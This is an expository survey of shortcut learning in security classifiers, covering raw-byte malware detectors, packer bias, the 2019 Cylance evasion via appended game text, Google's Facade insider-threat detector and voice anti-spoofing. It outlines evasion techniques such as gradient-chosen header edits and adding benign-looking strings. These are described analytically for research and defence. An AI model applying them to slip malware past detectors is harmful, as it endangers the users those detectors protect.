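The easiest harmless Windows programs to collect are those that come with Windows, and a malware detector trained on them can learn to recognise Microsoft's software. Raff, Barker and colleagues (2017) report in *Malware Detection by Eating a Whole EXE* that their own earlier models had learned "from Microsoft" instead of "benign" and did badly on files from other sources. For their next detector, MalConv, they obtained training files from an antivirus company. MalConv reads a program's raw bytes, and other teams have since examined which bytes its decisions depend on.

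### From raw bytes to a verdict

Windows programs use the Portable Executable (PE) format. Each file begins with a DOS header, a leftover from the operating system that preceded Windows. The only fields in it that still matter are the letters MZ at the start and a number that gives the position of the PE header. The PE header and the optional header after it tell Windows how to load the program. A table then lists the *sections*, the blocks that hold the program's content. Compiled code is usually in a section named .text, and other sections hold material such as data and icons.

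Compilers round sections up to a fixed size, which leaves unused *slack bytes* between them. The format also allows extra bytes after the last section, known as the *overlay*. A malware author can therefore change parts of a file without changing what the program does.

MalConv reads up to two megabytes of a file and converts each byte into eight learned numbers, so that it treats byte values as symbols rather than quantities. Its 128 filters examine the file in consecutive windows of 500 bytes. For each filter, the network keeps only the strongest response anywhere in the file, and its last layers turn these 128 responses into a probability that the file is malware. A pattern can therefore affect the result wherever it appears, and one suspicious window in a large program may be enough for the network to classify the program as malware.

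Raff and colleagues trained MalConv on 400,000 of the company's files, half of them malicious. They tested it on other files from the company and on a public set that combined harmless programs from a Windows installation with malware from the VirusShare collection. They compared it with a model based on short runs of bytes (*byte n-grams*) and a network that read only the PE header. The table gives balanced accuracy, which counts the two classes equally, in per cent.

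| Model | Public files | Company's files |
|---|---|---|
| MalConv | 88.1 | 89.6 |
| Byte n-grams | 87.0 | 92.5 |
| Header only | 90.8 | 83.7 |

Raff and colleagues later trained MalConv and the n-gram model on two million of the company's files. MalConv rose to 94.0% on the public files and 90.9% on the company's. The n-gram model fell to 82.6% on the public files but stayed at 91.6% on the company's, so a test on the company's files alone would have missed most of the decline. Training on five times as much data from one source had apparently fitted the n-gram model more closely to that source.

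### How much weight the header gets

Raff and colleagues also located the regions of 224 files that produced MalConv's strongest responses. The PE header contained 61% of the regions that indicated malware and 58% of those that indicated a harmless program. The researchers considered this an improvement because the n-gram model had taken almost all its information from the header.

Demetrio, Biggio and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Vulnerabilities of Deep Learning to Adversarial Malware Binaries*, judged the same tendency more harshly. They studied a version of MalConv that reads one megabyte, using an attribution method called *integrated gradients*. It compares a file x with a neutral baseline x′ and gives input i the contribution

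IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα,

where f is the network's output. The integral adds up the effect of the input as the baseline gradually turns into the real file, and all the contributions together equal f(x) − f(x′). The researchers used an empty file as the baseline. A file full of zeros was unsuitable because MalConv already gave it a 20% chance of being malware.

MalConv gave more weight to the PE and optional headers than to any other part of the program. It also gave weight to some bytes of the DOS header that Windows ignores. The body of the paper reports that the .text section had a large effect on the classification, so the abstract's conclusion that MalConv learns nothing meaningful from the code and data sections is too strong.

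Demetrio and colleagues then changed only the 58 bytes of the DOS header that Windows does not use, using the network's gradients to choose new values. The network classified 52 of the 60 altered malware samples as harmless. The changes would not fool a human analyst, who could easily see and undo them.

This experiment shows that changing the unused bytes can change the verdict, but not that MalConv relies on them for ordinary files. Demetrio and colleagues describe those bytes as the same in every Windows program. If so, they can't help distinguish malware from benign files. Changing them may instead affect the verdict because of the size of MalConv's windows. A 500-byte window at the start of a file covers the DOS header and usually much of the PE header, so unusual values in the DOS header can disturb the filters' response to the PE header.

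The rest of the header describes how a program is built, and some of that may distinguish malware for good reasons, so relying on it is also not a shortcut in itself. MalConv was similarly accurate on the public files and the company's files, which suggests that much of what it had learned was not specific to one collection. Relying on header details that reflect where the training files came from would be a shortcut, but neither team separated these details from the useful ones.

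### Space that compilers leave empty

In *Empirical Quantification of Spurious Correlations in Malware Detection*, Perasso, Lozza and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how much weight such networks give to parts of a file that should not matter. They compared MalConv with BBDNN, a deeper network that reads only the first 100 kilobytes of a file. Both were trained on EMBER, a public collection of Windows programs. They tested the networks on 210 malicious programs, 30 from each of seven types, and 210 harmless ones from the system folder of a new Windows 11 installation.

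For each file, the researchers computed integrated gradients and the share that fell in each region R,

share(R) = ‖IG_R‖² / ‖IG‖²,

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared contributions. They averaged the shares over all files and scored each network by subtracting the shares for the DOS header, slack bytes and overlay from the share for code. A positive score means that code received more weight than the three irrelevant regions together. The table gives the shares in per cent, and its last column is the remainder.

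| Network | Files | Code | Slack bytes | DOS header | Overlay | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MalConv | Harmless | 53.9 | 25.7 | 4.9 | 0 | 15.5 |
| MalConv | Malicious | 51.1 | 9.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 32.7 |
| BBDNN | Harmless | 48.0 | 40.8 | 2.3 | 0 | 8.9 |
| BBDNN | Malicious | 55.3 | 11.2 | 2.7 | 0 | 30.8 |

MalConv ranked first, with a score of 0.294 against 0.250 for BBDNN. The averages of the rows are slightly lower, at 0.291 and 0.232, but give the same order. The ranking depends entirely on the harmless files, since the same calculation on malware alone gives BBDNN 0.41 and MalConv 0.35. All the harmless files came from Windows itself, so the heavy weight on slack bytes may reflect how Microsoft builds its software. The harmless files may also have contained more slack than the malware, but Perasso and colleagues do not report the amounts.

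Perasso and colleagues measured only attribution and did not overwrite the slack bytes to see whether the verdicts changed, as Jacobs and colleagues had done with packet headers. The attribution results also fit poorly with the earlier finding about headers, because everything outside the listed regions, including the PE and optional headers, received at most a third of the weight. Squaring the contributions favours a few large values over many small ones, which may explain part of the difference.

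Perasso and colleagues call the analysis preliminary and acknowledge that it covers only 420 files and two networks. They also note that 283 of the files were too long for BBDNN and 100 were too long for MalConv. An overlay comes at the end of a file, so a network never received the overlay of a file that was too long for it. The zeros in the table are therefore weak evidence that the networks ignore overlays. The label "code" is also loose, because many malicious programs had no .text section and the researchers used the first section marked as executable instead. In a compressed or encrypted program, that section may not contain readable code.

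### Packed programs

*Packing* a program means compressing or encrypting it with a tool called a packer, which adds a small routine that restores the original when the program runs. Malware authors pack their programs to hide them from scanners, while legitimate companies do it to protect their code from copying. A detector that never runs the program can examine only the packed form, and it may learn to classify packed programs as malicious.

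Aghakhani, Gritti and colleagues (2020), in *When Malware is Packin’ Heat*, found that this would be a poor rule. In three years of files from a security company's customers, about 75% of malware was packed, and so were up to 50% of the harmless programs. With these figures, Bayes' rule gives

odds(malware | packed) = odds(malware) × 0.75 / 0.50.

Learning that a program is packed therefore raises the odds that it is malware by only 50%. If one program in 101 is malicious, the probability rises from 1.0% to 1.5%.

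To test what classifiers learn, the researchers collected 50,724 programs encountered in actual use and labeled them based partly on what each did when run. Of these, 4,396 were harmless and unpacked, 12,647 harmless and packed, and 33,681 malicious and packed. They then packed the same programs with nine common packers and one of their own, producing another 341,444 files. Because they had packed both harmless and malicious programs with each tool, they could control whether the packer predicted the label.

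The researchers extracted 56,543 features per file and reported results for a random forest, the best model in most of their experiments. When its training data contained packed malware and only unpacked harmless programs, the model wrongly flagged 2.6% of new unpacked harmless programs and 23.4% of packed ones. It had learned more than "packed means malicious", since it still classified about three-quarters of the packed harmless programs correctly. In a similar test on files the researchers had packed themselves, it flagged 99.8% of packed harmless programs. They had used the same nine packers on the harmless test files and the training malware, so the model had probably learned to recognise those packers.

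A reversal experiment supports this explanation. The researchers trained the forest on harmless programs from four packers and malware from the other five, then swapped the packers for the test, repeating this for every possible division of the nine. Accuracy was between 0.01% and 12.6%, compared with 50% for guessing. As with the Android detectors and their stores, scores so far below guessing mean the model was following the wrong signal.

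Adding packed harmless programs to the training data reduced false positives on packed files. The rate fell from 99.8% to 16.0% when all the harmless training programs were packed, with the packers evenly represented. In the experiment on programs from actual use, however, the false-positive rate on unpacked files rose from 3.2% to 16.2% as such files disappeared from the training data.

These results may settle whether MalConv avoided the packing shortcut, as Raff and colleagues suggested it might have. They had found that MalConv associated sections created by UPX, a popular packer, with both harmless programs and malware. Aghakhani and colleagues also tested MalConv and got results similar to those for the random forest. Whether a network learns the shortcut probably depends less on its design than on whether its training data include enough packed harmless software.

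### Packers missing from the training data

Packers leave more of a program visible than researchers often assumed. When Aghakhani and colleagues trained and tested on one packer at a time, so that packing could not reveal the label, the random forest still made fairly few errors. UPX, for example, keeps one imported function from each software library the original program used. Themida usually keeps a record of the tools that compiled the program, and this record alone gave 89% accuracy.

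The researchers next left each packer out of the training data in turn and tested the forest on programs packed with that packer. The table shows the false-positive rates as percentages.

| Packer in the test | Trained on the same packer | Trained on the other eight |
|---|---|---|
| kkrunchy | 9.4 | 83.1 |
| PECompact | 9.9 | 47.5 |
| tElock | 6.1 | 43.7 |
| Obsidium | 5.5 | 17.4 |
| UPX | 4.0 | 11.2 |
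| PELock | 7.2 | 7.3 |
| Themida | 6.5 | 6.2 |
| MPRESS | 8.1 | 5.4 |
| Petite | 3.5 | 5.2 |

When a packer was missing from training, the false-negative rate stayed below 5%, so nearly all the extra errors were false alarms. The forest's most important features came from the headers of CAB archives, a Microsoft format for compressed files. These headers appeared in about 39% of the harmless programs but only 4% of the malware, and most packers leave them intact, so the forest had learned to treat them as a sign of a safe program. The researchers had managed to use tElock or PECompact on few harmless programs with CAB headers, and the forest flagged many harmless files that lacked them. kkrunchy caused false alarms because it removes version information, another clue the forest had used to recognize safe programs.

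The reverse problem appeared when the researchers trained the forest on programs packed with all nine packers and tested it on packed programs from actual use. It missed about 42% of the malware. Malware authors often write their own packers, which could explain much of the failure, but the two collections also differ in other ways.

The researchers' own packer encrypts the whole program, so it should leave nothing to learn from. The forest still reached 72.7% accuracy, mainly by using file size and entropy (how random the bytes appear). Harmless programs in the collection were larger than malicious ones, and encryption does not hide the difference. When the researchers removed those two features and reselected the others using a balanced set of encrypted files, accuracy fell to 50%. File size, which had nothing to do with what the programs did, was also available in every earlier experiment.

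### Six commercial engines

In February 2019, Aghakhani and colleagues submitted packed programs to VirusTotal, 6,000 harmless and 6,000 malicious for each packer. They examined the verdicts of six commercial engines that, according to their makers or VirusTotal, used machine learning to classify files without running them. The results for the packer UPX are typical.

| Engine | Harmless files flagged (%) | Malicious files flagged (%) |
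|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78.4 | 77.6 |
| 2 | 70.0 | 69.4 |
| 3 | 76.0 | 76.3 |
| 4 | 82.8 | 83.0 |
| 5 | 67.3 | 66.9 |
| 6 | 85.5 | 86.0 |

For every packer, each engine flagged harmless and malicious files at rates within two percentage points of each other, so an alarm did almost nothing to distinguish them. Legitimate companies buy several of these packers. In another test, the researchers used Themida to pack 613 programs from a new Windows 10 installation, and at least five of the six engines flagged 553 of them.

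Aghakhani and colleagues conclude that the engines detect packing instead of malware. The high alarm rates fit this conclusion, but the cause is less certain than in their own experiments because they could not inspect the engines' training data. A company might also flag packed files with a hand-written rule. VirusTotal engines other than the six had similarly high error rates, which makes it harder to blame machine learning alone. VirusTotal discourages using its service to compare products, and the researchers say they did not intend to rank them.

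False alarms of this kind can also cause systematic label errors in research datasets that rely on VirusTotal. Aghakhani and colleagues suspect that some datasets already mislabel packed harmless programs as malware for this reason.

### Text from a game in Cylance's detector

The best-documented commercial case concerns Cylance, an antivirus company then owned by BlackBerry. On 18 July 2019, the Australian security firm Skylight Cyber reported that text from a popular online game made Cylance's detector accept known malware. *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019) describes how the firm's researchers studied the product's code and found its scoring system.

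The detector reduced each program to 7,000 features, and a neural network turned these into a score from −1 (malicious) to 1 (harmless). Many of the features depended on which pieces of text appeared in the file, and text is easy to add without changing what a program does. When the researchers added the game's text to Mimikatz, a tool for stealing passwords, its score rose from −0.85 to 0.9999.

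They then tried the method on the ten most prominent malware programs of May 2019, and all ten evaded detection. On a larger sample of 384, they reported a success rate of close to 90%. CPO Magazine gave 83% for the larger sample, and the official advisory, CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), gave about 85%. Cylance told CERT that the method had succeeded only 50% of the time in the company's own tests. The advisory does not describe those tests, so the company may have used different malware or different text. The advisory concludes that an attacker would need little effort at either rate.

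The two sides also disagreed about the word "universal", which Skylight had used because the same text worked on almost any program. In its first notice, BlackBerry (2019) confirmed that the method could bypass the product's anti-malware component. Three days after the disclosure, it said that the bypass was not universal and affected one of several anti-malware components in certain circumstances. Skylight, however, had run altered programs on machines protected by Cylance, and no other part of the product had stopped them. The method failed on at least a tenth of samples, so it was not strictly universal, but it was general enough to be useful to an attacker with no special skill.

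### Learned model or added override

Cylance's detector also compared each program with a few dozen known groups of files. If a program closely matched a group, the detector treated it as safe or malicious regardless of the neural network's score. Skylight suspected that Cylance had added this mechanism to correct false positives and false negatives. One of the groups was named after the game.

*How to Train Your AI*, a comment published that week by the analyst firm KuppingerCole, blamed the safe list and argued that Cylance should have trained its main model better instead of adding exceptions. But according to Skylight's account, the fault was in the neural network. Skylight's researchers had considered imitating a file on the safe list but rejected the idea, because a match depended on thousands of features and many were hard to change. They used the list only as a clue, guessing that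 Cylance had later retrained the network to accept the game, which might have made the game's text a strong sign of safety.

BlackBerry's description of the fault supports Skylight's account. BlackBerry (2019) said in its 21 July statement that the method manipulated a specific type of feature and could lead the model to a wrong conclusion. None of the corrections it listed concerned the override. The advisory mentions the override but treats the case as an example of a common weakness in machine learning, that models rely too heavily on particular details.

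The evidence therefore suggests that the learned model was the direct cause, while the override showed the researchers where to look. Skylight later reported that text from many other games worked just as well, which an exception for one game would not explain. The override and the model's behaviour may still share an origin. Aghakhani and colleagues point out that games use many of the same techniques as malware, for example to prevent cheating, so a detector must either flag many games or learn to favour them.

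Unlike the shortcuts based on capture-file headers and packers, this one does not have to come from a fault in the data. In ordinary use, a file full of a game's text is probably that game, so the rule stays accurate until somebody copies the text into another file. Tests on new files from a different source could therefore miss the shortcut.

Aghakhani and colleagues found the same weakness in a random forest, even after training it on harmless and malicious files from the same packers. They took 2,494 malicious programs that it had detected and added byte sequences and text more common in harmless software. After an average of 34 additions per file, it classified 2,483 of the programs as harmless.

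### The fix and how far it was tested

BlackBerry listed three changes: the software that extracts features would detect tampering, the model would detect when certain features had a disproportionate influence, and it would no longer use the features that were easiest to manipulate. The company corrected its cloud scoring by 21 July and sent an update to customers' computers. A *monotone classifier*, in which added content can never make a file appear safer, would prevent this type of attack, but BlackBerry did not say it had adopted one.

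The CERT Coordination Center expected the update to stop the published text from working and to make similar methods harder to find. It doubted that the update would stop all of them, because thousands of features remained. It based this doubt mainly on experience with other neural networks, such as those for face recognition, and acknowledged that it had no public evidence about program files. It recommended using other defences alongside machine learning.

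On 7 September, Skylight said the method still worked on Cylance's home edition, but Skylight had not been able to check the business edition, which Cylance said it had fixed. BlackBerry then asked SE Labs, a company that tests security products, to examine the business edition. According to BlackBerry's *Bypass Remediation Independently Validated* (2019), SE Labs altered several types of common malware with Skylight's techniques and others, and the product's machine-learning features detected every version.

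That result is good evidence that the update stopped the known method, but weaker evidence about new ones, because BlackBerry's summary does not give the number of samples or describe the additional techniques. It also gives no false-positive rate. If the text features had helped the detector accept games, removing some of them could have brought back the false alarms.

### Newer detectors and cheaper analysis

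Researchers continue to build detectors that read raw bytes. *Bytes to Threats* (2026) replaces MalConv's filters with a transformer, the type of network behind large language models, and says an advantage of such detectors is that they need no hand-picked features. Headers, slack bytes and packers still provide clues to a transformer, so it needs the same checks as MalConv.

The figures for the six commercial engines date from February 2019 and cannot serve as error rates for current products. The effort an attack requires may also have fallen since then. Skylight had to take Cylance's product apart to find the right text to add, and Elze, in *The Defensive Stack Is Exposed*, reports that language models have made such work much faster. In internal evaluations of five commercial security products, analysis that had taken skilled engineers weeks took days. Elze did not test whether the products'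 models had learned shortcuts, but obscurity does less to protect a shortcut in a commercial detector if outsiders can inspect the model in days.

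## Insider-threat detection from access logs

An employee who steals documents, or an outsider using an employee's password, opens files that the account has permission to open. The theft requires no malware or unusual packets, so often the only clue is that the files have nothing to do with the employee's job.

Organisations have few confirmed insider cases to train a classifier on, and the next case will probably involve different people and files. An alarm based on access volume misses anyone who takes a single valuable document. False alarms are also a bigger problem than in most of the cases covered earlier, because a company that logs 10 million events a day would get 10,000 false alerts at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

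### How Facade judges an access

*Facade* (Kantchelian, Neo and colleagues, 2024) describes a detector that Google has used since 2018. The detector monitors access to documents, database tables, and internal sites and services. It splits each event into an *action* and a *context*. The action describes the document or other resource by listing who has used it before, with more weight for frequent users. The context describes the employee by type of job, length of employment and colleagues, such as the people the employee meets or reviews code with. The detector does not read the document itself.

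One neural network turns the action a into a list of numbers, E_A(a), and another turns the context c into a list of the same length, E_C(c). The suspicion score is

f(a, c) = d(E_A(a), E_C(c)),

where d is the cosine distance, which is 0 when the two lists point in the same direction.

Facade uses *contrastive learning*, in which a network learns to tell matching pairs from mismatched ones. It treats each action in the log, paired with the context of the employee who took it, as normal. It requires no labelled attacks because it creates stand-ins for suspicious events by pairing one employee's action with another's context, making ten mixed pairs for each real one. If Alice and Bob have each opened one document, the log gives two real pairs and two mixed ones.

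Kantchelian and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the best possible model ranks events by their *lift*,

lift(a, c) = P(a, c) / (P(a) P(c)).

The numerator is how often the action and context occur together in the log, and the denominator is how often random mixing would pair them. Training lowers the score for real pairs and raises it for mixed ones, so a pair's final score depends on this ratio. If accountants perform 1% of all logged actions but half of the actions on a payroll table, the lift is 0.5/0.01 = 50 and the score is low. If they perform only 0.01% of the actions on a chip design, the lift is 0.01 and the score is high. A document's rarity alone does not raise the score, because the denominator accounts for how often the document is used.

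### Why mixed pairs invite a shortcut

The two halves of a mixed pair come from different people, whereas both halves of a real theft come from the same person. If both halves reveal the user's identity, the network can separate real from mixed pairs just by checking whether the identities match.

| Pair | User in the action | User in the context | Training label | Result of the matching rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
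| Alice opens a chip design for her work | Alice | Alice | Normal | Normal |
| Bob opens a payroll table for his work | Bob | Bob | Normal | Normal |
| Alice's action with Bob's context | Alice | Bob | Suspicious | Suspicious |
| Bob's action with Alice's context | Bob | Alice | Suspicious | Suspicious |
| Bob later opens the chip design to steal it | Bob | Bob | None | Normal |

The rule classifies all four training pairs correctly, and it would do equally well on held-out pairs made in the same way. In use, it never flags an event as suspicious, because both halves of each pair come from the person who opened the file. The earlier shortcuts came from how researchers collected their data, but this one can arise even from flawless logs, because the training method creates the suspicious examples.

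The proof about lift does not prevent this. If each half of a pair contains only the name of user u, the lift of a real pair is P(u)/P(u)² = 1/P(u), which depends on how active the user is and not on the file. A network could therefore learn the lift exactly without learning to detect misuse.

Kantchelian and colleagues describe a pathological model that needs no training. The only feature in both halves of the model is the username. A fixed function maps each username to one of M rows of random numbers, where M is much larger than the number of users. The score is the cosine distance between the two halves' rows. A real pair uses the same row twice and scores 0. A mixed pair scores above 0 unless its two usernames share a row, which happens with probability 1/M. The model separates real pairs from mixed ones almost perfectly, but it gives every access in the log the same score.

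Less obvious identifiers can have the same effect. A request to an internal website may include a login cookie, a description of the user's browser or a web-address parameter that names the user. Timestamps can also reveal which pairs are real. If the action includes the time of the event and the context includes the time of its own last update, frequent updates make the two times close in real pairs and usually far apart in mixed ones.

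### A controlled test with pictures and captions

Bleeker, Hendriksen and colleagues (2024), in *Demonstrating and Reducing Shortcuts in Vision-Language Representation Learning*, measured the effect of such a leak outside security. They trained networks to match images with captions, and marked the image and caption in each pair with a number unique to that pair. When the test included the numbers, the networks matched images and captions perfectly. The table shows the percentage of images whose top-ranked caption was correct when the test had no numbers. For the last column, the network also had to reproduce a summary of the caption's meaning during training, which makes it harder to ignore the rest of the text.

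| Network | Dataset | Trained without numbers | Trained with numbers | With numbers and the extra task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VSE++, trained from scratch | Flickr30k | 52.6 | 0.1 | 24.7 |
| VSE++, trained from scratch | MS-COCO | 42.2 | 0.0 | 3.9 |
| CLIP, already trained on other data | Flickr30k | 86.9 | 57.2 | 64.0 |
| CLIP, already trained on other data | MS-COCO | 63.8 | 13.6 | 18.9 |

VSE++ had learned almost nothing except the numbers, although the images and captions still contained all their original information. CLIP kept some of its earlier knowledge but did worse than before the additional training. Numbers on only the images or only the captions did little or no harm, so the damage came from the match between them. Bleeker and colleagues also reused numbers across pairs, and performance fell further when fewer pairs shared a number. By analogy, a browser description could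 weaken an access detector even if many employees share it.

### Testing for leaks

To expose such shortcuts, Kantchelian and colleagues validate on events later than any in the training data. They also hold out a random half of the users and resources, remove every event involving them from training, and validate only on events that involve at least one of them. A network that has memorised which cookie belongs to which employee should do badly on this test, because the held-out employees' cookies were not in the training data.

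Kantchelian and colleagues report that the method works well in their experience, but they give no figures and claim only that it detects some shortcuts. A network that can compare any two identifiers, including new ones, might pass the validation. The pathological model, for example, has memorised nothing, so testing it on new usernames alone would not reveal its shortcut. The method also omits held-out usernames from the features, which would stop the model from matching them, but the model could still match the name of a known employee who opens a held-out document.

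Facade's features avoid the obvious leaks by listing colleagues instead of the employee's name in the context and leaving the time out of the action. A set of colleagues can still be almost unique to one person, and that person may be on a document's list of past users. A network that links the set of colleagues to that person's entry on the list has learned that people return to documents they have used before. This is relevant to the task, but it means a thief's repeat visits to a document will look less suspicious than the first.

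### Fifteen employees posing as thieves

Google tested Facade on simulated attacks by 15 volunteers, all full-time employees interested in cybersecurity and most of them software engineers. Over two weeks, they used their own accounts to look for secrets about a media-sharing platform, a future hardware product, AI research or security research. They chose their own targets and took no data out of the company. Investigators later identified 980 log events from the attacks.

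Facade trained on a year of logs ending 90 days before the exercise. Its developers ranked the attack events among all other activity and calculated what share of events analysts would have to inspect to reach them. Because attacks are rare, this share is almost the same as the false-positive rate. The daily numbers below assume 10 billion events a year, roughly the size of the log after Google removed repetitive entries.

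| Share of events inspected | Events per day | Attack events found |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0003% | About 80 | The highest-ranked one |
| 0.001% | About 270 | Four, all from the hardware scenario |
| 0.01% | About 2,700 | Almost 10% of those in the hardware scenario, and some from two other scenarios |

At the paper's headline false-positive rate of 0.0003%, Facade therefore found one of the 980 attack events. Kantchelian and colleagues argue that one detection is enough because it would start an investigation that could uncover the rest. But they consider inspecting single events too expensive to be practical on its own.

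Facade therefore also ranks employees by their activity over the past seven days. It groups each person's similar actions and adds up the highest score from each group, so that hundreds of near-identical log entries do not inflate the total. It also ignores unusual events shared by several people with similar colleagues. With ten investigations a day, this method found three or four of the 15 attackers. Ten people are less than 0.01% of Google's workforce, but ten investigations a day add up to about 140 over two weeks, of which 2% to 3% would concern an attacker. The calculation assumes that analysts recognise every attacker they investigate.

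These results make it unlikely that Facade relies only on matching identities, since such a model would have ranked the attacks no higher than other events. A model trained on data ending a year before the exercise performed about as well at the lowest false-positive rates, which suggests that Facade does not depend on short-lived identifiers such as cookies. Neither result rules out that Facade relies partly on shortcuts.

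The exercise suited Facade in one respect, because Google had asked the volunteers to look for information outside their normal work, which is what Facade measures. Kantchelian and colleagues acknowledge that Facade cannot detect an employee who misuses files relevant to the job, and Google relies on other defences for that.

Evidence from a deployed system is valuable, but here it comes entirely from Google, which built Facade. Google has released the code, but no outside group has access to the logs or the trained model. Kantchelian and colleagues, who presented the work at the USENIX Security conference in August 2026, report that Facade discovered several unknown malicious events in its first weeks of use, but they do not say how many. A 2025 conference talk by Kantchelian, Bursztein and Neo, *FACADE High-Precision Insider Threat Detection Using Contrastive Learning*, describes seven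 years of successful use, also without counting the cases.

### Systems that learn to grant or refuse access

Facade is designed to detect misuse of permissions that employees already have. *Machine Learning in Access Control* (2022), a survey, describes proposed models that make the permission decision itself. Documented shortcuts in these systems are hard to find, perhaps only because few people have looked for them.

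*Toward Deep Learning Based Access Control* (Nobi, Krishnan and colleagues, 2022) describes a research prototype that predicts permissions from information about the user and the resource. One of the paper's datasets contains 32,769 records of manual decisions to allow or deny Amazon employees access, about 93% of them approvals. The prototype was biased towards approval and wrongly granted a large share of the requests that people had denied. A model that approved every request would have a precision of 0.93, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.96, so a high F1 on this dataset is weak evidence that a model can refuse the right requests.

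On an artificial dataset, Nobi and colleagues used integrated gradients to find the fields that most influenced their prototype's decisions. In 4,581 denied requests, they then replaced those fields, one after another, with values from an approved request. Changing one field turned about 5% of the denials into approvals, and changing two turned about a third. These results show which fields affect the decision, but not that the prototype had learned a shortcut. Some of the altered requests may have deserved approval, since a user who moves to another department may be entitled to different files. Nobi and colleagues do not report whether the dataset's rules would have approved them.

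They also warn that a model can inherit human errors and biases from its training data. If managers routinely approve requests from one department without checking them, a model that does the same is copying a flawed decision process. It reproduces wrong labels for the same reason that people assigned them. This differs from learning an artefact, which could happen even if every label was right. For example, if the company stored approvals and refusals in different formats, a model could learn the shortcut of predicting the decision from the format.

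A test on new decisions by the same managers could expose the second model's flaw if the company had changed how it stored those decisions. The first model would still score well because the managers would still be making the same mistakes. Somebody would have to check the past approvals against the access policy to find that model's errors.

Facade can also learn past misuse as normal behavior, since it treats everything in its training log as normal. Kantchelian and colleagues tested this by adding copies of the simulated attacks to the training data. With up to four copies, Facade could still find some attack events when analysts inspected one event in 100,000. With 256 or more copies, it did worse than random selection because it had learned the attacks as normal.

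## Voice and touch authentication that recognised the recording or the device

Facade, the access-log detector, looks for activity that doesn't fit the account's owner. Biometric authentication is meant to stop an impostor earlier, by checking a physical or behavioural trait such as a person's voice or how they swipe a screen.

*Verification* compares a new sample with samples the owner gave earlier to decide whether they come from the same person. *Spoof detection* decides whether the sample is genuine or has been synthesised, altered or replayed. A voice system needs both because, as *Do Layer Rankings Survive Silence Trimming?* (Elabid and Arar, 2026) points out, developers designed speaker verification to reject other people, not synthetic copies of the owner. The two tasks also allow different shortcuts. A spoof detector can learn how researchers recorded the genuine samples, and a verifier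 can learn which phone the owner uses.

### The equal error rate

Both kinds of system usually accept a sample if its score is above a threshold. A higher threshold keeps out more impostors or fakes but also rejects more genuine samples. The *equal error rate* (EER) is the error rate at the threshold where the two kinds of error are equally common. Suppose a test has 200 genuine samples and 1,000 from impostors:

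| Threshold | Genuine samples rejected | Impostor samples accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4 (2%) | 150 (15%) |
| 0.5 | 10 (5%) | 50 (5%) |
| 0.7 | 30 (15%) | 10 (1%) |

The equal error rate (EER) is 5%. Guessing gives 50%, and an EER above 50% means that the scores tend to rank the two classes in the wrong order. In a small test, the false acceptance and false rejection rates may never be exactly equal, so *CLRM* (2026), a paper on fake audio, averages them at the threshold where they are closest. Rates of 5% and 6% would give an EER of 5.5%.

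The equal error rate (EER) doesn't depend on how common attacks are, but it slightly understates the error because the threshold is chosen using the test labels. *FETA* (Georgiev, Eberz and colleagues, 2022), a study of touch authentication, reported an EER of 8.7% with thresholds chosen this way. The error rose to 10.2% when the thresholds were set on the training data, as they must be in a real system.

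### Silence at the ends of a clip

ASVspoof is a series of public challenges in detecting fake speech. The "logical access" part of its 2019 dataset contains fakes from text-to-speech systems and from voice conversion, which makes a recording of one person sound like another. The training set has 2,580 genuine clips and 22,800 fakes made by six systems. The evaluation set has 7,355 genuine clips and 63,882 fakes from 13 systems, 11 of which use methods absent from the training set.

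Müller, Dieckmann and colleagues (2021), in *Speech is Silver, Silence is Golden*, noticed that the genuine clips tend to have much longer silences at both ends than the fakes. Text-to-speech systems usually produce no silence there, and their developers often trim it from the training recordings. Elabid and Arar measured a median leading silence of 0.77 seconds for genuine clips and 0.05 seconds for fakes in the evaluation set.

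Müller and colleagues trained a small neural network on only the length of the leading silence. It reached an EER of 15.1% and an accuracy of up to 85%. The EER is more informative, because accuracy means little when about 90% of the evaluation clips are fake.

The team then trained full detectors, first on the original clips, then on clips with the silence trimmed from both ends. The table gives the EER, in per cent, on the evaluation set.

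| Detector | Original clips | Trimmed clips |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 5.9 | 27.2 |
| CNN with recurrent layers | 7.5 | 26.3 |
| LSTM | 8.3 | 27.3 |
| RawNet2 | 3.6 | 15.5 |

(For RawNet2, Müller and colleagues do not state whether they trimmed the test clips as well as the training clips.)

In a separate test, trimming the silence from only the evaluation clips raised the equal error rate (EER) of an LSTM trained on the original clips from 7.4% to 35.3%, which shows that this detector depended on the silence.

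The retrained detectors' results are harder to interpret, because trimming could also have removed legitimate evidence. But the CNN trained on trimmed clips had an EER of only 0.7% on the development set, whose fakes come from the same six systems as the training set. The speech itself therefore contained plenty of evidence about familiar systems, but little of what the CNN learned from it carried over to unfamiliar ones. The silence cue did carry over, because most of the new systems also left out silence. On this dataset, the shortcut generalised better than the features the detectors learned from speech, so a good score on fakes from new systems, normally a sign that a detector has learned something general, could come from the shortcut.

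### When silence is real evidence

One reply is that synthetic speech really contains less silence. In *The Impact of Silence on Speech Anti-Spoofing*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) measured the share of each clip that is silent, including pauses between words. It averaged about 40% in genuine speech and was much lower for most text-to-speech systems. The researchers attribute the gap partly to natural pauses being hard to predict from text. Voice conversion starts from a real recording, so it keeps the original pauses.

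The sound within a pause can also help detectors, because a real pause may contain breathing or the faint sound of lips meeting, which synthesis often distorts or omits. Zhang and colleagues tested this by muting all the speech and training a detector, SENet, on what remained. The table compares SENet's EER, in per cent, with that of a simple score based on the proportion of each clip that is silent. A10 is a text-to-speech system and A18 is a voice-conversion system.

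| Information available | All 13 systems | A10 | A18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of silence only | 18.2 | 0.4 | 46.3 |
| Silent parts, with speech muted | 6.2 | 0.7 | 6.2 |
| Whole clip | 1.1 | 0.4 | 1.2 |

The amount of silence identified speech from A10 almost perfectly but barely helped detect speech from A18. SENet could still detect most of A18's fakes from the silent parts alone, so the faint sounds in those parts probably contained traces of the voice conversion.

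Zhang and colleagues also removed all silence, including the pauses within sentences. The EER of AASIST, a detector that reads the raw waveform, rose from 1.6% to 23.8%, and retraining it on clips without silence lowered this only to 21.0%. These figures overstate the effect of the silence at the ends alone, and they depend on how the silence was removed. With a coarser silence detector, which left more pauses in place, the retrained SENet's EER was 8.7% instead of 20.1%.

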